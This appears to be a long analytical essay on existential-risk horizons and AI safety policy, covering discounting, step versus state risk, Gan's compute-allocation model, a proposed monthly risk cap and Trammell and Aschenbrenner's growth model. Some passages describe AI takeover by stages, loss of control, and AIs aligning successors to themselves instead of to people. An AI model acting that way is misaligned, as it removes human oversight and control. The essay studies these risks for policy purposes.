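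A horizon of a few centuries makes sense for someone who expects later generations to understand the danger better. Present governments then have to keep the world safe long enough for their successors to find a lasting solution, much as MIRI intended with its stable period. A total risk of 10 per cent over three hundred years allows an annual risk of about 1 in 2,800. The weakness is that the successors may set another three-hundred-year horizon instead of finding that solution.

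Economists usually reach a similar horizon by discounting, which gives each future year less weight than the one before. At a constant discount rate r, the weights of all future years add up to about 1/r, so an endless future counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years if r is 1 per cent, and about 29 if r is 3.5 per cent. *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2002), by the economics consultancy Oxera, sets out a schedule for the British Treasury's guidance that starts at 3.5 per cent. The rate drops to 3 per cent after 30 years, 2.5 per cent after 75, and eventually 1 per cent, to reflect uncertainty about future rates. On this schedule, a loss in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today.

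Whether this is a good reason to ignore distant catastrophes depends on why one discounts. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the Treasury's formula as r = δ + L + μg. The last term, μg, reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. That justifies discounting money, but it does not make their survival less important. L is an allowance for catastrophes, so using it here would be circular. A more dangerous world would have a higher discount rate, which would shorten the effective horizon and make the test easier to pass.

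That leaves δ, pure impatience. Its defenders can argue that people do care more about the near future and that governments should respect their preferences. Stern's team rejected it on the ethical ground that being born later does not make a person's welfare matter less. It discounted future welfare only for the chance that nobody would be alive to enjoy it. Setting that chance at 0.1 per cent a year gives an effective horizon of a thousand years.

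People who think all future lives matter equally have reason to look as far ahead as there could be lives to protect. The horizons in their work vary widely. Thorstad (2023) collects several in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For a humanity that never leaves Earth, Bostrom assumed a billion years, MacAskill 500 million, and Greaves and MacAskill one million. Greaves and MacAskill also considered ten billion years for a humanity spread across the solar system and ten trillion for one spread across the Milky Way. Keeping the total risk over ten trillion years to 10 per cent would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 95 trillion.

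One could also set no time limit, because every date seems arbitrary and nobody knows what a civilisation millions of years old could survive. Then no constant rate is low enough, and only the falling-rate standard remains. That standard is stricter than necessary if physics sets an end date, but it doesn't require anyone to guess that date.

### Thorstad on the billion-year horizon

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that very long horizons can make an enormous task look small. His main example is from 2013, when Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, Bostrom wrote, would then be worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10⁻⁸ times 10¹⁶ is 10⁸. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects that the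 reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Even such a small reduction, he argues, can require a huge change in the risk per century.

After a reduction of that size, humanity must have at least a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the billion years. That is ten million centuries, so if the risk per century is a constant r, (1 − r)^10,000,000 must be at least 10⁻⁸. Thorstad puts the required r at about 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives −ln(10⁻⁸) divided by ten million, or about 1.84 in a million. His figure is slightly stricter than necessary, giving humanity roughly a one in ten million chance of lasting, but the slip does not affect his argument. The risk would have to fall to about a ninety-thousandth of Ord's one in six for the present century and stay there for ten million centuries, and even then humanity would almost certainly not last. Cutting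 the total risk to 10 per cent would require a rate about 175 times lower than that.

Thorstad also thinks that focusing on cumulative risk draws attention to things people cannot control. People today can perhaps reduce the risk in this century and the next few, but he doubts they can do much about the risk a million centuries from now. He therefore prefers to state risks per century.

Thorstad's calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century, which critics reject. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that we should give some real credence to humanity reaching a state with almost no extinction risk, perhaps with the help of very advanced AI. A 1 per cent chance of reaching such a state and lasting a billion years is already a million times higher than Thorstad's threshold. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will ensure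 long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, and describes this as a subjective judgement.

If the risk can fall, a small improvement now can have the effect that Bostrom described. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through this century and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of lasting a billion years. Raising its chance of getting through this century from 80 to 80.001 per cent adds one in a hundred million to its chance of lasting a billion years, without reducing the risk in later centuries.

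The critics are right that a constant rate is only one possibility, but they still need a reason to expect the rate to fall so far. A reader who commented on *Contra Thorstad* points out that the case for reducing existential risk now requires the extra premise that a dangerous technology, if used well, can bring the risk from all other technologies down to zero. Someone who does not believe in superintelligence has little reason to accept that premise.

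## Sorting AI dangers that end from those that continue

People who ford a river are in danger only until they reach the far bank, while people who live on its flood plain are in danger for as long as they stay. Bostrom applied this distinction to existential risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A step risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and the world incurs it once per passage. A state risk accrues for as long as the world remains in a given condition. (Ord's name for a step risk is "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.)

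Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the EA Forum wiki, explains that a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth is exposed for another year. That is a reason to end a state risk as soon as possible. A step risk begins only when a transition begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or to delay.

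The yearly rate of a step risk, however, depends on how quickly people take the step. If a transition carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and takes one year, the hazard rate during that year is about 10 per cent. If the same transition takes a century, the rate is about 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in the Stern Review, but the total risk is still 10 per cent. An official who applied the low-rate standard during a slow transition could declare the danger over while most of the risk was still to come.

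The low-rate standard works well after the transition, because a pure step risk leaves no later hazard. The official only has to confirm that the transition is complete. The wiki entry calls AI perhaps the clearest human-made step risk, and anyone who agrees can naturally say that the danger ends once the rate is low.

The entry also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. This conclusion is too quick, because human-made risks can persist. The danger of nuclear war, for example, did not end when countries finished building the weapons. AI could also leave the world in a condition that stays dangerous, so each of the main AI dangers needs separate treatment.

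### Five AI dangers

The best candidate for a one-time danger is loss of control while people build the first systems beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, describes this period, which runs from an AI that fully automates coding to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has ever had to control a system like that, so the first attempt is unusually dangerous, but it can happen only once. If it succeeds, people will have a working method and a very capable assistant for the next attempt.

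But other developers will go through the same transition. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and a later developer may not know or use the methods that worked for the first. If five developers each ran an independent 10 per cent risk of failure, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 59 per cent. The danger ends with the first success only if that success makes later attempts safe or prevents them.

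Loss of control could also recur with every later generation of AI. An aligned system might prevent this if it were better than people at aligning its successor and passed on that ability indefinitely. But methods that work at one level of ability may fail at the next. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists several dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and concludes that people will have to adapt AI safety to each level of development. A generation with a hidden flaw could also make the next one worse. The AI Futures Project worries that AIs doing research might align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

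If each of ten generations of AI carried a 10 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be 35 per cent. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, the chance would be about 81 per cent however many followed. The danger would also end if people stopped advancing AI at some level of capability, by choice or because of physical limits. Otherwise, the falling-rate standard applies to generations much as it does to years.

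Misuse looks more like a state risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so the danger lasts as long as anyone might want to misuse it.

The case for treating misuse as temporary is that a new capability does the most harm before defences catch up. A model that can design a virus is less dangerous once people have the vaccines and air filters to stop it. But new capabilities may keep arriving. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of the last hundred years, including the atomic bomb and biological weapons, are compressed into one decade. Misuse would be mostly a one-time danger if invention then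 slowed down, but people would keep needing new defences if it continued at that pace.

Gradual loss of human influence is the hardest of the five dangers to put a date on. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better or more cheaply, until people could no longer take the decisions back. This could be seen as a single period of danger, in which societies work out which powers people will keep, write them into law, and either hold on to them or lose them for good. But the pressure to hand over power would return every year, because a company that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage whenever a competitor did not. Institutions that resisted for a century might give way in the next.

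It is also unclear when such a catastrophe counts as having happened. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for AI takeover, which it expects to happen in many steps, each giving AI a little more power. An early threshold might be when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. A late one might be a billion deaths, which could come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. Someone who measured the hazard rate by the late threshold could record decades of low risk after the outcome was settled.

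Part of the risk of war between AI-armed states is temporary because it comes from the race to build superintelligence, which ends if someone wins or the rivals reach a settlement. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and national security, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the risks are greatest in a tight race.

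The danger from a race for AI dominance might never quite end. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance. They compare it to nuclear deterrence. If it worked, it could prevent an all-out race and keep any state from winning, but the world would then depend on deterrence every year, and each act of sabotage could start a war. Such a war would count as an existential catastrophe only if it caused extinction or permanent ruin, and Scouras doubts that even a full nuclear war would do so.

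Only the first of these dangers is close to a pure step risk, and only if one success protects everybody. The other four could each leave a hazard that continues after the most dangerous years, so an estimate of total risk needs one term for those years and another for the years that follow.

### One passage and its aftermath

Suppose the passage to advanced AI has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and H is the cumulative AI hazard between the end of the passage and some chosen horizon. The chance of surviving to that horizon is then

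survival = (1 − p) × e^(−H).

If p is 10 per cent, the chance of survival is at most 90 per cent. The later hazard determines how far below that it falls.

| AI hazard after the passage | 100 years later | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Constant at 0.01% a year | 89% | 81% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.01% a year, falling by 1% a year | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

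The low-rate standard would hardly mislead someone who looks only a century ahead, because getting through the passage removes almost all of the danger in that period. A passage with a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe has a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which a constant rate of 0.01 per cent a year takes about 1,050 years to match. Over longer periods, the hazard after the passage is greater than the hazard during it.

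People who have survived the passage can drop the (1 − p) from their calculation. In the constant-rate world, their chance of surviving the next thousand years rises from 81 to 90 per cent, although surviving the passage has not reduced H.

How a world survived affects H. A world that learned to align AI reliably has a lower later hazard than one that survived by luck or one that depends on a fragile agreement not to build more powerful AI. H should therefore describe the worlds that survive, whose safety measures may be much better than average.

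### Gan's model of the passage

Even a short passage contains both kinds of risk, because people are already using powerful AI systems while they build stronger ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a single AI lab in this position. The lab divides its compute (its chips and the electricity that runs them) among paying customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Gan uses the passage described by the AI Futures Project, which takes 18 months at full speed, and defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

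Gan's hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0, where coding is fully automated, to 1. The state hazard h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in the world. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying k(F) by v, the speed at which capability is rising, gives a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and an increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

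At full speed, the total risk is 75 per cent, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard. Three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which the lab crosses in only the last three months because AI has greatly accelerated research by then. The hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. If it stayed at that final level, the chance of catastrophe within a single month would be about 70 per cent.

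The model also needs a figure for how much safety research helps. The AI Futures Project judges that a system of risk assessments could reduce the 75 per cent risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the beginning, which implies that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Twelve months of research would cut the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not yet very dangerous, and the new total of about 0.51 gives a 40 per cent risk.

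Gan then considers a policy that learns first and develops later. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not make its models more capable. It then follows the original 18-month development path. Compute doubles every six months, so the lab now has four times as much, and the path takes one eighth of it rather than the half it would have taken a year earlier. The lab uses the remaining seven eighths for more safety research.

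This policy reduces the total risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers receive no services for 30 months and so lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. The 8 per cent figure assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the fit implies. This is the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the hazard below Gan's ceiling of 4.9 per cent a month across all companies. At the fitted productivity, the risk is 2 per cent.

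These inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 and 40 per cent figures "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also cites much lower forecasts of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had median answers of 5 to 10 per cent. The fall from 75 to 8 per cent therefore comes from combining these judgements, and is not evidence that a year of safety research would have that effect.

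The result depends heavily on the assumption that lessons learned from weak models also protect people from strong ones. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as capability rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, keeping Gan's ceiling would require safety research about 7 per cent more productive than the fit implies. If all of the knowledge remained useful, the policy would still work with research 31 per cent less productive than the fit implies.

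Gan also counts hazard only during the passage, as the AI Futures Project does, so in the main version of the model the risk drops to zero when the passage ends. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), makes the same assumption and suggests as a reason that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. Gan's policy does not produce the safe aftermath, so its success in the model is not evidence that the aftermath would be safe.

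Gan also tries versions in which the last model's state hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows. In these versions, Gan rescales the hazards so that the total risk at full speed, including the aftermath, is still 75 per cent. Without the rescaling, a continuing hazard would change the results greatly.

On the path with 8 per cent risk, the finished system has a state hazard of about 2.5 per cent a month. If this hazard continued and the lab returned to its usual level of safety research, the lower productivity would mean that the research reduced the hazard by about 6 per cent each month. The aftermath would then add about 0.41 to the cumulative hazard, raising the total risk from 8 per cent to 39 per cent. If safety knowledge stopped growing, the hazard would stay at 2.5 per cent a month, and catastrophe would become more likely than not within about two and a half years.

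### A monthly cap on risk

Gan's ceiling is a version of a policy the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. The group suggested that the American government could eventually require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below a set limit, for example 1 per cent per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the limit would apply to a weighted average of their estimates.

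The group also proposed simpler rules, such as a temporary pause or a minimum share of compute for safety research. It considers the cap the best option if governments can carry it out competently, because the cap rewards anything that makes AI safer. A company could comply by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

One per cent a month adds up quickly.

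| Time at 1% a month | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% |

The AI Futures Project worked backwards to get the 1 per cent. It assumed three leading companies and a total risk of around 40 per cent, close to the 42 per cent in the table, which it thought the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. The cap in this example is therefore the lowest risk the group considers achievable under competition, not a level it considers safe. The group would allow the government to relax the cap if China sped up. It calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. One per cent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

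A cap like this can still be useful, but only for a short period. If the alternative is a 75 per cent risk, holding three companies to a combined 42 per cent over 18 months would be a large improvement. But a single company at the cap would reach a 10 per cent total in ten and a half months. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project also has a wider international plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month from the start of 2027 to the start of 2040 would have a 79 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so a plan of that length would need a far lower cap.

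Complying with even a lower cap on risk would not show that the dangerous period had ended. A company can comply for a hundred months without the world becoming any safer. It may be below the cap because people have learned to control its systems, because it has temporarily stopped building stronger ones, or because the assessors have made a mistake. Only the first would justify lifting emergency measures.

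Assessors are likely to make mistakes at first. They would have some evidence, including safety incidents such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the AI Futures Project notes that an existing outside assessment of the companies by METR, a research organisation, contains no numerical estimate of risk. The group also expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates. It worries that a monthly cap may not reward long-term alignment research, because a company can comply by keeping its near-term risk low. This is a serious weakness under the falling-rate standard, because long-term research is what could keep the risk falling after the cap has gone.

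In Gan's results, a monthly limit only loosely controls the total risk. If all companies together stay below 4.9 per cent a month and the passage takes no more than 30 months, the total risk could still be as high as 77 per cent. A strict limit can even increase the total. When Gan assumes that safety research is only a quarter as productive and keeps the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, enforcing the limit raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because companies have to develop AI so slowly that the longer exposure outweighs the lower monthly risk.

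Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly. Like Ord's risk budget, such a limit would not reset each month. To show that the danger was over, governments would still need separate evidence that no dangerous steps remained, or that people could now take the remaining ones safely. They would also have to show that any remaining state hazard was small enough, or falling fast enough, for their chosen time horizon.

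### What slowing down does to each kind of risk

If people learn nothing from the extra time, slowing down increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, because a slower lab spends longer at each level of capability but still takes the same steps. Suppose the systems in use carry a state hazard of 1 per cent a month, and the steps together carry a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is about 19 per cent if the transition takes ten months and about 26 per cent if it takes twenty. The combined monthly hazard is lower throughout the slower transition, because the same step risk is spread over more months.

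Gan finds the same pattern in the full model. One rule cuts capability research's share of compute from 50 to 7.7 per cent, which lengthens the passage from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the total risk from 75 to about 80 per cent.

Another of Gan's companion papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), explains that a complete pause, by contrast, stops step hazard, while state hazard continues at the level of the existing systems and falls as safety knowledge grows. The overall rate may therefore look reassuringly low even though the next step is still to come. In Gan's main policy, the hazard doubles as soon as development resumes after the year of learning.

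Delay mainly reduces risk through what people learn during it. Gan calculates the value of a short pause as

value of a month = m × A − w,

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard from keeping the current systems in use. At the start of the passage, A is 1.386, m is about 0.086 and w is about 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Later, the systems in use are more dangerous and there is less hazard ahead to reduce. With safety research at its usual level, a pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16.

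This conclusion depends on the danger ending when the passage does. If a state hazard continues afterwards, A stays large to the end, and a delay late in the passage becomes much more valuable. Gan tests a rule that forces companies to use older AI models for their research, which mainly slows the final stages. The rule lowers the total risk by 7 percentage points if the danger ends with the passage, and by 30 if the last system's state hazard continues. Governments therefore need a view on whether the danger will continue after the passage to decide when to slow down, as well as when the danger is over.

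The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the delay for the late stages, when the risk is highest and more capable AIs can help with safety research. Bostrom recommends something similar for many cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. But he sets aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

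In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause at the beginning that moves compute from capability research to safety research leaves a total risk of 15 per cent, and starting later does not lower it. The best time to start moves to around month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge fades. Even then, waiting only lowers the total risk from 30 per cent to 27. The dispute over when to pause is largely about how well early safety knowledge carries over to later systems, which nobody has measured.

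A pause can change the risk even if people learn nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses for a year at the beginning crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster when it resumes, so it spends less time exposed to their state hazard. The total risk falls by almost 5 points. If the pause starts after about month 13, the total risk rises.

That calculation assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when capability jumps suddenly, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit or turn it into a loss. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement collapsed.

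Slowing AI also prolongs exposure to other state risks that AI might have ended. At the upper bound for natural extinction, one in 870,000 a year, a ten-year delay would add a risk of only about 1 in 87,000. If advanced AI would have removed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the same delay would add a risk of about 1 per cent. The delay would then have to reduce an AI step risk of 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent to keep the total risk from rising.

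## Testing whether growing wealth will drive the rate down

If some of the danger remains after the transition to advanced AI, anyone who applies the falling-rate standard needs a reason to expect it to keep shrinking. Some economists think growing wealth is such a reason, because richer people will give up more to stay alive.

The idea comes from research on the environmental Kuznets curve, a pattern in which pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once the country is rich. Richer people gain less from another factory and care more about clean air, so they accept stricter rules and pay for cleaner technology.

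Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this pattern to existential risk in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In his model, a society divides its scientists between consumer goods and safety. The hazard rate rises with the total amount people consume and falls with the total amount of safety they produce. Under moderate assumptions, the hazard rate follows an existential-risk Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as the society grows rich enough to put safety ahead of further growth. On this view, humanity may be in a time of perils because it can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that. Aschenbrenner also found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if the hazard grows strongly with the size of the economy and safety research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

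Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced this model with a simpler one in 2024 and revised the paper again in December 2025.

### The choice between consumption and safety

Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they took no precautions. It grows at a steady rate g. Let x be the share of this possible consumption that people actually take. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is then

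hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant. If technology improves by 1 per cent and x stays the same, the hazard rises by about α per cent. If people cut x by 1 per cent, it falls by about β per cent.

In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology without further precautions doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption at the old level would therefore halve its hazard.

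In the model, β must be greater than α. Otherwise the hazard would not fall even if people put every gain from new technology into safety, and they could survive only by letting their consumption shrink to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is above 1, so each further sacrifice for safety achieves less than the one before.

A single planner chooses x at every moment to maximise people's expected wellbeing, and discounts the future at 2 per cent a year in the example. At that rate, an endless future counts for as much as 50 undiscounted years, so the planner cares little about distant generations. If humanity lasts, it does so as a side effect of the planner protecting people in the next few decades.

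The last parameter, γ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Each time their consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ, so it falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. Consumption can raise wellbeing without limit if γ is 1 or less, but only up to a ceiling if γ is higher. In the example γ is 1.5, and people today already have about two thirds of the most wellbeing that consumption could ever give them.

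### Why the risk rises first, and what γ decides

A poor society values extra goods highly and has a less prosperous future to protect, so the planner sets x at 1, spending nothing on safety. The hazard then rises at α times the growth rate of technology. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and their future becomes more valuable. Eventually it becomes worthwhile for the planner to start spending on safety.

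From then on, the planner keeps the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption equal to the expected loss from the danger it adds. If C is consumption (A times x) and V is the discounted value of the future, this means

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × V.

If γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate must fall in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate halves each time consumption quadruples. In the long run, consumption grows by a steady percentage each year, so the hazard rate falls by a steady percentage too, and the cumulative hazard is finite.

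At exactly 1, an extra 1 per cent of consumption is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. V still grows, but only linearly, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With the example's other numbers, the chance of having survived would eventually halve each time the elapsed time doubled.

If γ is below 1, the benefit of extra consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, and the planner stops reducing the hazard. With γ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the rate settles at about 0.5 per cent a year, nearly five times the example's present rate.

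Lasting survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1, and its size then determines how fast the hazard falls.

| γ | Eventual fall in the yearly rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% a year | about 730 years |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | about 170 years |
| 2 | 0.7% | about 100 years |
| 3 | 1% | about 70 years |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, where several researchers have found values above 1. Those findings are reasonable evidence that γ is above 1 at present incomes. But the argument requires γ to stay above 1 however rich people become, including at levels of consumption that no economist has observed.

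### The worked example

In the example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is roughly the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constant c so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in the Stern Review. They also chose the inputs so that the rate peaks around year 100. The example illustrates how the curve works, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the world is or when the danger will peak.

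The hazard rate peaks at about 0.18 per cent a year and then begins to fall, eventually by only 0.4 per cent of its value each year. The chance of lasting survival, counted from year 75, is about 65 per cent.

Most of the danger comes after the rate starts to fall. More than 90% of the cumulative hazard after year 75 comes after the peak. The rate takes roughly 125 years from now to return to its present level, and nearly 700 years to drop below one in ten thousand. This world meets the falling-rate standard all along, but if an official announced at the peak that the worst was over, people would still face about a one in three chance of eventual catastrophe.

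To achieve this slow improvement, people consume less than a third of what their technology would allow by year 200, and about a fortieth by year 400. They are still far richer than people today because technology has improved so much. In the long run, possible consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and actual consumption by 0.8 per cent, so about three fifths of the growth goes to safety.

One unrealistic feature of the model is that people spend nothing on safety until the rate peaks, whereas real societies already spend something. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that about $100 million was spent in 2020 on work aimed specifically at existential risk. They consider this a large underestimate of the sacrifices made for safety, partly because it leaves out the goods people forgo when governments regulate dangerous activities. A different formula for the first small precautions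 would let spending begin while the rate was still rising, without changing the long-run result.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the model to argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of the hazard rate at each level times the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level. If later technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so a temporary burst of growth can't reduce the chance of lasting survival, which is already zero.

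The planner's choices add to this effect. A richer society chooses more safety, so growth makes the safer years come sooner. The prospect of faster growth also makes people more careful now, because they have a better future to lose.

In one calculation, technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead in year 75. The yearly risk immediately rises by about a fifth, which is the only effect people living through the jump would see. But humanity also skips ten years of exposure, and its chance of lasting survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

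If technology stopped improving, the hazard rate would stay at its current level forever, and catastrophe would become practically certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to sending the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster. Growth that is too slow would also rule out lasting survival. In the example, if technology grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to exceed 5.

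These results depend on looking very far ahead. If people froze technology in year 75, the yearly risk would stay at about 0.1 per cent, while with continued growth it would first climb to 0.18 per cent. The total risk would be lower with the freeze for a little under three centuries. Someone who cares only about the next century or two should therefore prefer stagnation, even though the same numbers imply that it is fatal in the long run.

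Stagnation can also be better if γ is below 1. A catastrophe is then certain eventually on either path, but a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives humanity an expected future of more than 900 years. Growth towards the 0.5 per cent floor would eventually reduce that to about 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this case.

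A temporary pause adds much less risk than a permanent freeze. In the example, a ten-year pause from year 75 adds about 0.011 to a remaining cumulative hazard of about 0.43. People would offset that increase if they used the pause to remove 2.5 per cent of the later hazard. Some commentators have nonetheless drawn stronger conclusions from the paper. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, treats it as a case against technological pauses because waiting "compounds" risk. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

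The paper's results are also about speeding up all technologies together. A halt on AI alone would let vaccines and pandemic detection keep improving, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may well lower risk more than changing the speed of all technologies. They also say that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

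### When the danger comes from the steps

The conclusion about speed changes if developing new technology is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a term for the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to make the same progress.

If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference to the total risk. Doubling the speed cuts the total by about 30 per cent if ζ is 0.5 and raises it by about 40 per cent if ζ is 1.5. AI developers who run more experiments at once may make mistakes they would have avoided by running the experiments in sequence, which would put ζ above 1. But they may also share warnings and safety tools across experiments, which would put ζ below 1.

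Acceleration can be safer when a planner responds to the danger. Once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the example's values of β and γ. Before then, the threshold is still 1. The example puts the present day 25 years before people begin making this sacrifice, so the higher threshold would not yet apply.

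The higher threshold also relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which helps however many biological experiments are under way. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself lacks this advantage. In AI safety, a published method that all developers can use is like the monitoring, while watching each company's most capable model for signs of misbehaviour is more like the equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is not a thorough study of this kind of risk.

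The 2025 revision puts more weight on finding the safest growth rate. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth increases consumption and reduces total risk. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that the safest rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. It still stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. Anyone using the paper to argue for faster AI development therefore has to show that development is now slower than the safest rate.

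### Why Jones's planner stops

The economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off but often reaches more cautious conclusions. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each proportional advance in technology carries a chance of catastrophe that does not depend on how fast people make it, and standing still carries no risk. When γ is above 1, the planner advances to some finite level of technology and then stops permanently, because extra consumption is no longer worth the risk of another advance. The condition for survival is slightly weaker than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, since catastrophe is avoidable even when γ is exactly 1.

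The two models have opposite implications for stopping because they rest on different assumptions about how dangerous existing technology is. Jones's assumption may be the better one for AI considered alone, at least until AI surpasses human ability. If existing AI systems cannot cause an existential catastrophe, a world that stops there faces no existential risk from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption fits a world that already contains nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and it would also fit one that stopped after building dangerous AI.

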